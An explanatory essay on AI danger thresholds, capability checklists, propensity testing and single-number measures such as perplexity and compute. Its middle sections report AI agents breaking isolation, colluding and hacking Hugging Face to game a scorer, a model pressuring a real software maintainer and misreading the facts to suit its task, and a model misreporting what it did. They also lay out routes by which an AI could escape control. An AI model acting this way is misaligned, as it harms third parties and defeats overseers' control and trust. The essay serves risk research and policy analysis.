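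The companies' policies also let them respond to rivals. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that it announces the change, judges that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than that developer. Anthropic now separates the measures it expects to take whatever others do from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. It argues that if a careful company stopped development, the least careful ones would set the pace. Two companies could therefore agree exactly on which capabilities are dangerous and still respond very differently when a model acquires them.

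### When nobody can tell whether a model has crossed

A threshold works best if people can agree whether a model is above or below it. Existing thresholds depend on phrases such as "meaningful counterfactual assistance", "reasonably hardened targets" and "dramatic acceleration", which careful testers could interpret differently. In its first policy, Anthropic tried to be more precise by specifying tests in advance and setting a safety margin, a sixfold buffer in scale between the model under test and the dangerous level. By October 2024 it had concluded that the science was too immature to determine how large a margin it needed. It replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue, from all the evidence, that a model was far enough below the threshold.

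That argument became harder to make as models approached the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the threshold then in force for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". In July the company added that the threshold had been hard to turn into a workable test.

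Anthropic responded by making less depend on its judgment about the threshold. The policy required a report on the dangers of misaligned models only above the threshold, so Anthropic promised to write such a report on sabotage for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it had crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 of the policy extended this approach, and Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, covering what they can do, how they tend to behave, which routes to harm it considered and how well its safeguards work.

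OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence, as it did with Astra in August 2026. This is safer than waiting for proof, but it works only if the company is willing to accept false alarms. Anthropic's reports are useful even when the experts disagree, because outsiders can examine the reasoning behind a judgement as well as its result.

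Outsiders can examine only what Anthropic publishes, and the company may remove sensitive details. Its policy requires an outside review when the missing information is important and the report covers a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. That threshold is ambiguous and Anthropic has found it difficult to apply, yet the company itself judges whether a model has crossed it. The trust that helps govern the company can also request a review.

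## What an AI would need to escape human control

Most company threat models involve a person who uses AI to do harm, such as a terrorist who wants a virus, but in a loss of control the danger comes from the AI itself. Some researchers consider this the gravest danger from AI, and their checklists include the capabilities an AI would need to cause it.

The best argument for worrying about an AI escaping human control is that people might be unable to recover from it. After a terrorist attack, people can arrest the attackers, repair the damage and tighten the rules. If an AI can prevent people from switching it off or changing its goals, those remedies work only as long as the AI allows them, so a single failure could be permanent. Unlike a human criminal, an AI can also run as thousands of copies that work at once without sleep.

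### From six superpowers to nine dangerous capabilities

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six tasks that could give an AI power over the world if it greatly outdid humans at them. He called such an advantage a "superpower":

- **Intelligence amplification:** making itself more intelligent.
- **Strategizing:** reaching distant goals despite intelligent opponents.
- **Social manipulation:** recruiting people, or persuading its guards to release it.
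- **Hacking:** taking over computers, money and infrastructure.
- **Technology research:** inventing weapons and surveillance tools, for example.
- **Economic productivity:** earning money to buy influence and resources.

Bostrom argued that an AI that can amplify its own intelligence could use that ability to gain the other five capabilities. Self-improvement is therefore the most useful warning sign of the six. The others come too late to serve as warnings, because an AI that already outclasses humanity at hacking or strategy may be impossible to restrain.

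Kaj Sotala, who writes about long-term risks from AI, argued in a 2018 book chapter that an AI could cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent. It would need only one "crucial capability", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people, at a high enough level. The level needed depends on the world's defences. For example, an AI that designs viruses is less dangerous if the world can produce vaccines within weeks. Sotala also observed that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if authorised to launch a country's nuclear weapons, so great access can make up for modest ability.

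Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI focuses on systems that have three properties together. Advanced capability means outperforming the best people at some kind of work that brings power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means pursuing goals by making plans based on a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model represents with reasonable accuracy what the AI could gain by having power over people. A program that designs excellent drugs but makes no plans of its own has only the first property, so Carlsmith's argument does not apply to it, though a terrorist could still misuse it.

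*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) turned these concerns into a list of nine capabilities that developers could test for: hacking, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Situational awareness means that a model knows what it is and can tell whether people are training it, testing it or using it. Self-proliferation covers several steps, including breaking out of the model's environment, earning money, buying computing power and running other AI systems on it.

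Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left out generally useful abilities, such as understanding text, even though an AI would need them to escape human control. Their list therefore contains far fewer human abilities than the psychologists' lists, and several entries, such as self-proliferation, have no human equivalent.

### Assuming the worst about intentions

Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers using the list treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, *assuming* that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. They count harm as extreme if, for example, it kills tens of thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

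Under the rule, once a model has enough ability, the developer needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model will behave as intended before releasing it. The rule applies even without evidence that the model will misbehave. Evidence about propensity can justify a release, but it can't remove the "highly dangerous" label. This is a sensible precaution, because a developer who is wrong about a model's intentions may not be able to correct the mistake.

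The rule also covers the whole set of abilities, because Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest cases to combine several. They add that a user, hired workers or another AI system can sometimes supply a missing ability, so a single weakness is less reason to call a model safe.

The rule will become less informative as AI improves. If every leading model could do extreme harm under the worst assumptions, they would all count as highly dangerous, and developers could not use the rule to decide which to release. That decision would depend on propensity and access.

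### Abilities that every route needs

An AI could escape control in several ways, and few abilities are necessary for all of them. The table below applies the nine capabilities to three imagined routes. In the first, the AI breaks out of a company's computers and survives elsewhere. In the second, it stays inside the company and sabotages the research that produces its successors. In the third, it wins people's trust until they give it authority they cannot take back.

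| Capability | Breaking out | Sabotage from inside | Winning authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term planning | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Situational awareness | Needed | Needed | Helpful |
| Deception | Helpful | Needed | Needed |
| Hacking | Needed, unless an insider helps | Helpful | Not needed |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Can replace hacking | Not needed | Needed |
| Political strategy | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
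| AI development | Helpful | Needed | Not needed |
| Self-proliferation | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Acquiring weapons | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

These ratings are rough judgements, but the overall pattern probably does not depend on the exact ratings. Only long-term planning is necessary for every route, because each route takes many steps and people will put obstacles in the way. Situational awareness and deception are nearly as necessary. Most of the other capabilities can substitute for one another, so a model that lacks one of them may still have a route open. The ability to acquire weapons affects whether an AI could escape less than it affects how much harm the AI could do afterward.

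Self-proliferation is an awkward checklist item because it covers almost every step of an escape. A model that could do every step except buy computing power would fail a single test for self-proliferation, even though it would be one improvement away from escaping. Testers get more warning if they score each step separately.

### The case that ability predicts little

A list of an AI's abilities doesn't show what it tends to do or what its owners let it access. Similarly, many people could poison a neighbour, but hardly any do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, develop this objection to capability checklists most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, with people staying in charge.

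The argument is that a system has to perform reliably in less important decisions long before an organisation lets it make important ones. Suppose a company asks a robot to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible, and the robot ignores traffic laws or steals the paper clips. The company would shut it down and redesign it, so a robot that took orders so literally would never get the chance to run a factory.

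Narayanan and Kapoor also think people have many ways to control a capable system besides making its goals perfect or approving its every action. Under the principle of "least privilege", long established in computer security, a system gets only the access its task requires. Monitoring lets people step in when it behaves unexpectedly, and automatic circuit breakers stop it when it passes a safety limit. Other AI systems can help check its work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but regard this as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

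Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. An asteroid posed a similar kind of risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it was not, and more observations settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis.

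If they are right, a checklist should give more space to access than to ability. An AI company can withdraw a permission in minutes, but removing an ability may take months of training, if that is possible at all. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings already partly does this by including access as well as ability.

The main reply is that propensity is much harder to measure than ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls measuring propensity "a significantly harder scientific problem" in *Investigating models for misalignment*. Testers can ask a model to break into a practice network and see whether it succeeds. To find out whether it would break into one unasked, they have to create an opportunity that it mistakes for a real one.

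UK AISI gave three Anthropic models chances to sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company, and none of them did. But when asked, the models could reliably tell such tests from ordinary work. The institute also warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. The lack of sabotage is therefore weaker evidence of good intentions than it appears, and developers have some reason to prepare for sabotage by a very capable model even if it passes such tests.

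### Measuring willingness separately from skill

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, tried to isolate propensity by giving models dangerous abilities they might otherwise lack. Each model could complete its task with either of two simulated tools, one safe and one harmful. The instructions warned against the harmful tool and explained the damage it would do. The safe tool then returned error messages, and the researchers put the model under pressure, for example with a deadline or a shortage of resources. They ran 979 scenarios under six kinds of pressure, or 5,874 tasks in all, covering hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and self-proliferation.

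Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool in 79% of cases under pressure, the highest rate among the models tested, while OpenAI's o3 had the lowest. OpenAI's o4-mini used the harmful tools 15.8% of the time when they had alarming names, and 59.3% of the time when they had innocent names but the same warnings. The model seems to have reacted much more to the names than to the consequences.

The simulation gave the models both the ability and the access, so the scores reflect only what the models chose to do. Sehwag and colleagues found that these choices were only weakly related to a model's general capability. If this holds for newer models, a measure of general capability cannot replace tests of propensity.

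The design probably exaggerates how often a model would misbehave in ordinary work, because the safe tool never works and the model can finish the job only by doing harm. A careful employee would stop and report the problem. But real tasks are sometimes impossible too, and a very similar situation arose at OpenAI in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It launched tens of thousands of agents (running copies of a model that can take actions) and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. They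 took control of some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Surprisingly, the agents were only trying to cheat on their exercises, and many had exercises that could not be solved in the intended way. They had worked out the answers but believed that the automatic scorer would reject any obtained improperly. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI's version of the scorer never made this check, so the attack did not benefit the agents' scores.

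The agents clearly had hacking skill, persistence and the ability to divide up work. METR found that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the rest. Testing a single agent would have underestimated what the group could do, which is a problem for any checklist that rates one copy of a model at a time.

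OpenAI's investigation found that the agents had a strong tendency to cheat and to keep going when a task looked impossible. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved any of 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another. Training had rewarded complex forms of cheating in the model mainly responsible, and they had become more common as it was trained. The agents also influenced one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

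OpenAI had not given the agents internet access, but they obtained it by exploiting flaws in the company's systems. This is a serious problem for an approach that relies on limiting permissions, because a model that is good enough at hacking can sometimes change its own permissions. The company had also switched off some usual safeguards for these tests and was not monitoring the agents' reasoning. It later estimated that its monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

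OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in these exercises can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. Such tendencies can vary with the setting, so testers need to measure them wherever people will use the model, including inside the company that built it.

Some of the nine capabilities turned out to be unnecessary. The agents did not have to copy themselves, because OpenAI had already launched thousands of them. They also did not understand their situation well, since they were wrong about the scorer. Situational awareness may be necessary for a long campaign against human control, but an AI can do serious damage while badly misjudging its situation.

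Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that the main lesson is how self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes, not that an AI went rogue. The agents were pursuing a better test score and showed no sign of seeking power over anyone, but that trivial goal was enough to lead them to break into Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

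The incident also supports part of the "normal technology" view. OpenAI quarantined the model and tightened isolation, internet access and monitoring, the kinds of control Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But the incident counts against their expectation that a system has to prove itself in unimportant work before it can do damage, because the agents were still in testing when they broke into Hugging Face.

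### The UK institute's incident and its replays

In the same month, the UK institute found that models had taken unauthorised action against real people during its own hacking tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and created fake accounts to press the person who maintains the project to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

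This time the internet access was deliberate. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with the open internet available and some safety filters disabled to see everything they can do. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. The access explains how the model could reach a real person, but not why it attacked in some runs and stayed within its task in most.

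Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated "persona", which might suggest an innocent mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident in a simulation. During long tasks, a summary replaces the full record of earlier work, which would otherwise grow too long for the model to consider. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue.

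With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet it still attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section instructing it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Asking a model about its intentions is therefore a poor way to measure propensity, even when its answers are correct.

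Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. Every invalid argument they found in the model's explanations supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue. If these were ordinary errors, some would have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was finishing the task.

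They tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common such attacks are. Each scenario had a clear target and an unrelated third party that the model could attack instead. The Opus and Mythos models are Anthropic's and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack on a third party | Main reason for holding back in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
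| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had attack rates of zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected an attack to fail. If GPT-5.5 became better at hacking and nothing else changed, it might start to attack. This could help explain why attack rates rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then to GPT-6 Astra.

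This pattern seems to conflict with PropensityBench, where capability and propensity were largely unrelated. The results probably differ because PropensityBench gives every model a working tool, so a weak model can misbehave as easily as a strong one. In the institute's scenarios, a model has to carry out the attack itself. A lack of skill can therefore hide a bad tendency, and a low rate of misbehaviour is reassuring only if the model could have succeeded.

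Small rates can also add up. If a model attempted an attack in 0.3% of runs, the figure for Mythos 5.1, and a company gave it 1,000 similar tasks, the chance of at least one attempt would be

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This treats the runs as independent. The Hugging Face agents were not, since they encouraged one another.

The newest models' results are hard to interpret because the models may suspect a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but later Anthropic models did so much more often. These later models' low rates of misbehaviour could mean that they behave better or that they recognise the test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of runs that the results it saw were fabricated, so its 32% rate may overstate what it would do to a real person.

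Situational awareness belongs on a danger checklist, even though the July incidents did not depend on it, because a model that can recognise a test can make every other result on the list less reliable. Testers should measure how often a model identifies a situation as a possible test and report that rate beside each propensity score.

A model's suspicions can also be dangerously wrong. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A checklist should record the access a system actually has, which may be quite different from what its testers intended.

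### A more capable model that OpenAI did not release

A company has already withheld a model because of its propensities. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before its planned October release, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

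OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had become more deceptive and did not always tell users the truth about what it had or had not done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Access would have made both faults more serious. A false report about a finished task is a nuisance in a chat, but it could hide a disaster if the model has permission to change a company's records.

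OpenAI had released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, even though it had reached the company's highest level for hacking. Both models would probably count as highly dangerous under the rule that Shevlane and colleagues propose, so OpenAI could not have used that rule alone to decide to release one and shelve the other. It based that decision on tests of propensity. By then OpenAI also required models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use them, and the July incident suggests that such a check is most urgent at that stage.

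The case also shows that a checklist entry for deception should cover how often a model misleads its own users. Shevlane and colleagues instead define deception as a set of skills, such as telling believable lies and keeping track of what to conceal. Any model that can write a good novel probably has many of these skills, so having them hardly distinguishes one leading model from another. How often a model misleads its users is more informative, and OpenAI could measure it well enough to stop a release.

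### Tests of self-replication

Some researchers think no AI system should be able to self-replicate. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two freely available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had created working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials respectively. The researchers had told the models to do this and had given them the files and tools they needed, so the experiment showed some ability to copy software but did not test whether the models would try to replicate unprompted or could gain access on their own.

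RepliBench, which the UK institute published in April 2025, breaks replication into parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the model's own files, installing them on another computer, and staying there. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed at least one task variant more than half the time in 15 of 20 task groups when given ten attempts at each. The models could rent computers and copy files past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running. RepliBench concludes that none of the models then posed a credible threat of self-replication.

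Those results are now old. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of computing clusters at both Hugging Face and OpenAI, so obtaining computing power may now be less of an obstacle. None of these tests shows that a model would try to spread without being instructed to. PropensityBench did test whether models were willing to self-proliferate, but in a simulation where the difficult steps were already done for them.

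The most useful thing for a checklist to measure is probably whether copies of an AI can keep running after people start trying to remove them. Any program can easily copy files, and a company that runs thousands of agents has already made the copies, but people lose control only if they can't shut those copies down.

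## Whether one measure of general capability could replace the list

Testing a model separately for hacking, persuasion, replication and every other listed ability is a lot of work. If these abilities rise together as AI improves, a company could track one measure of general capability and strengthen its safeguards whenever a model passes a set level. That measure would also cover dangerous abilities nobody thought to list. Rival companies could also agree on a number more easily than on a phrase such as "meaningful counterfactual assistance".

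### How perplexity works

OpenAI's chief scientist made the most prominent proposal of this kind in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which it repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. To find its perplexity, researchers show the model text it has not seen before and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

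perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

Suppose two models each predict the same two tokens:

Model A gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, so its perplexity is √(2 × 8) = 4. Model B gives each a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is √(2 × 2) = 2.

Model A has a perplexity of 4, meaning that its predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for Model A and 0.69 for Model B.

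### Pachocki's case for common limits

Pachocki thinks the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a vast amount of text. This is plausible because a model that has learned some mathematics, for example, will be better at predicting the next line of a proof. Ordinary benchmarks also stop being informative quickly, as ARC-AGI-3 did in eight months, while loss, the measure of a model's prediction error, has remained informative since GPT-3.5.

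OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, measured on code from its own systems that it had kept out of their training. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with different levels:

| Approximate loss | Model | Abilities that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
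| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | A newer model | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |

Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing problems appeared one after another in a single internal chat thread. Pachocki thinks a similar burst could come in AI research as early as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring work could hardly keep up. He expects more very important abilities to appear at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know which.

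He therefore proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone, and would then move to the next limit. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, points out that Pachocki does not specify the first limit or its milestone, or explain who would check that companies complied.

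The limits would need to come soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI already has an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732. At the recent rate, OpenAI's loss would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months.

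Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses. Each company measures loss on its own data, so the figures are not directly comparable. Nobody knows how low loss can go, and near that minimum a tiny improvement could correspond to a large gain in ability. Nor can anyone tell from a model's loss what it can do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A limit of 0.70 might therefore take effect well before or well after a dangerous ability appears.

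### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on December 4 by publishing the losses of the company's models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three reasons not to base a limit on it alone.

One problem with using loss as the single measure is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and a longer Chinese account, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026), report the figures behind this argument. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

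| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates a model's likely minimum capability, but not its maximum. On that reading, a low loss is a good reason to add safeguards, but models with a high loss may still need them.

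The second drawback is that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers do not pay for a low loss. 凤凰网 lists several ways to do this, such as changing the final phase of pretraining or leaving the training text and test text in different formats. To look worse on a capability index, the developer would have to sell a weaker product or lie about its results.

Finally, a limit on pretraining could push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase its score. OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating in this way before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Kaplan offers some early evidence from four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from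 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it was in a test, which may partly explain its better score, and four models from one company cannot settle the question.

A limit on pretraining might still be safer in one respect, because models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

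Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures:

- A capability index calculated after all training is complete.
- Tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it.
- An estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results on unreleased models. Two of the three additions concern specific dangers, so this alternative is closer to a short checklist than a single number. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants people to watch how much AI contributes to building new models and whether monitoring is improving.

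### How much a cap would slow progress

Kaplan's examples show that models with the same loss can differ greatly, but not how much this would matter in practice. Ivanov estimated the effect in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and had 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

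Ivanov measured the loss of the base model from which developers had built each one. A linear equation then predicted the finished model's score on the Epoch index from this loss and the model's release date. The two together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year:

6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%

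The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 75%. If the same relationship holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Models would need about 23 months (16 to 34 across the interval) to gain what they would otherwise gain in 12. That would be a considerable achievement, but a company would be badly mistaken to treat the cap as a ceiling on capability.

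Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to the leading companies, especially if a cap forced them to put all their effort into other methods. Progress could then be faster than the estimate. It could also be slower, because developers of open models can learn from the outputs of stronger models, and a cap would eventually hold those stronger models back too.

Ivanov also measured perplexity on web pages and other text, and the choice of text made little difference to the result. This helps answer one objection to OpenAI's figures, that loss measured on code might fall simply because developers now train more on code. The sudden acceleration in OpenAI's figures is still hard to explain, because capability indices did not speed up to match. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports one hypothesis from METR, that models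 differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

### Compute, combined benchmarks and task length

Lawmakers have used training compute more than any other measure. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 to identify frontier models. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and has less room to manipulate it than a test score. But better training methods steadily lower the compute needed for a given ability. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, well below the state threshold.

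Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there points out that the largest models may have used more, since Anthropic said only "most". Even so, a threshold of 10^26 operations already misses some of the models it was meant to catch. Since June, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 operations, which would help until training methods improve again.

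The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, measures the finished model instead. It uses item response theory, a method test designers developed to compare people who had answered different questions. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, and a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. Researchers can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones, and do not have to run every test on every model.

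Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that from April 2024 the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast as before. By November 2026, Fable 5.2 had reached 179.4 on Anthropic's version of the index, and an unreleased Anthropic model had reached 186.3. The index includes the gains from reinforcement learning that loss leaves out. But a company can calculate a model's score only after training it, and cannot tell from a high score which abilities produced it.

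METR's task-length measure is easier to interpret. METR records how long skilled people take to do each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" could help predict whether an AI can sustain a long attack. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

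METR has since added much longer tasks, and in November it put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Models can have long horizons on programming tasks and still lack judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from Epoch scores with companies' records of real work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long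 as Google's. A threshold of one month, for example, would therefore mean something very different if it were measured on benchmarks rather than real work.

### Do AI abilities rise together?

A single measure of general capability can replace the list only if the listed abilities rise and fall together across AI systems. Researchers can check this with factor analysis, the method psychologists used to map human abilities, by treating each model's test scores like those of one person.

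The early results were mixed. In 2023 David Ilić analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found a single factor that accounted for 85% of the variation in scores. In 2024 Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and again found a general factor, along with a smaller factor common to the tests of knowledge and of reading and writing. They questioned whether the general factor measured intelligence or only how much a model had learned.

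Ryan Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, studied 29 models on 27 tasks in 2023 and concluded that the models' abilities were "not monolithic". Three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) fitted the scores better than one. This suggests that a single score would leave out useful information, although there could still be a general factor, since the three could rise together.

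In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto used principal component analysis, a closely related method, on eight benchmarks and nearly 80 models. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variation among the models, and the first three together for about 97%. Much of the variation left after the first component concerned mathematics and programming. In November 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI also found a large general component in newer benchmarks. The next component separated models that were good at acting with tools but weaker at vision and mathematics. Burnham named this pattern "Claudiness" because it was so typical of Anthropic's models. Skill at acting with tools matters greatly in a cyberattack, so even a small second component could be important for safety.

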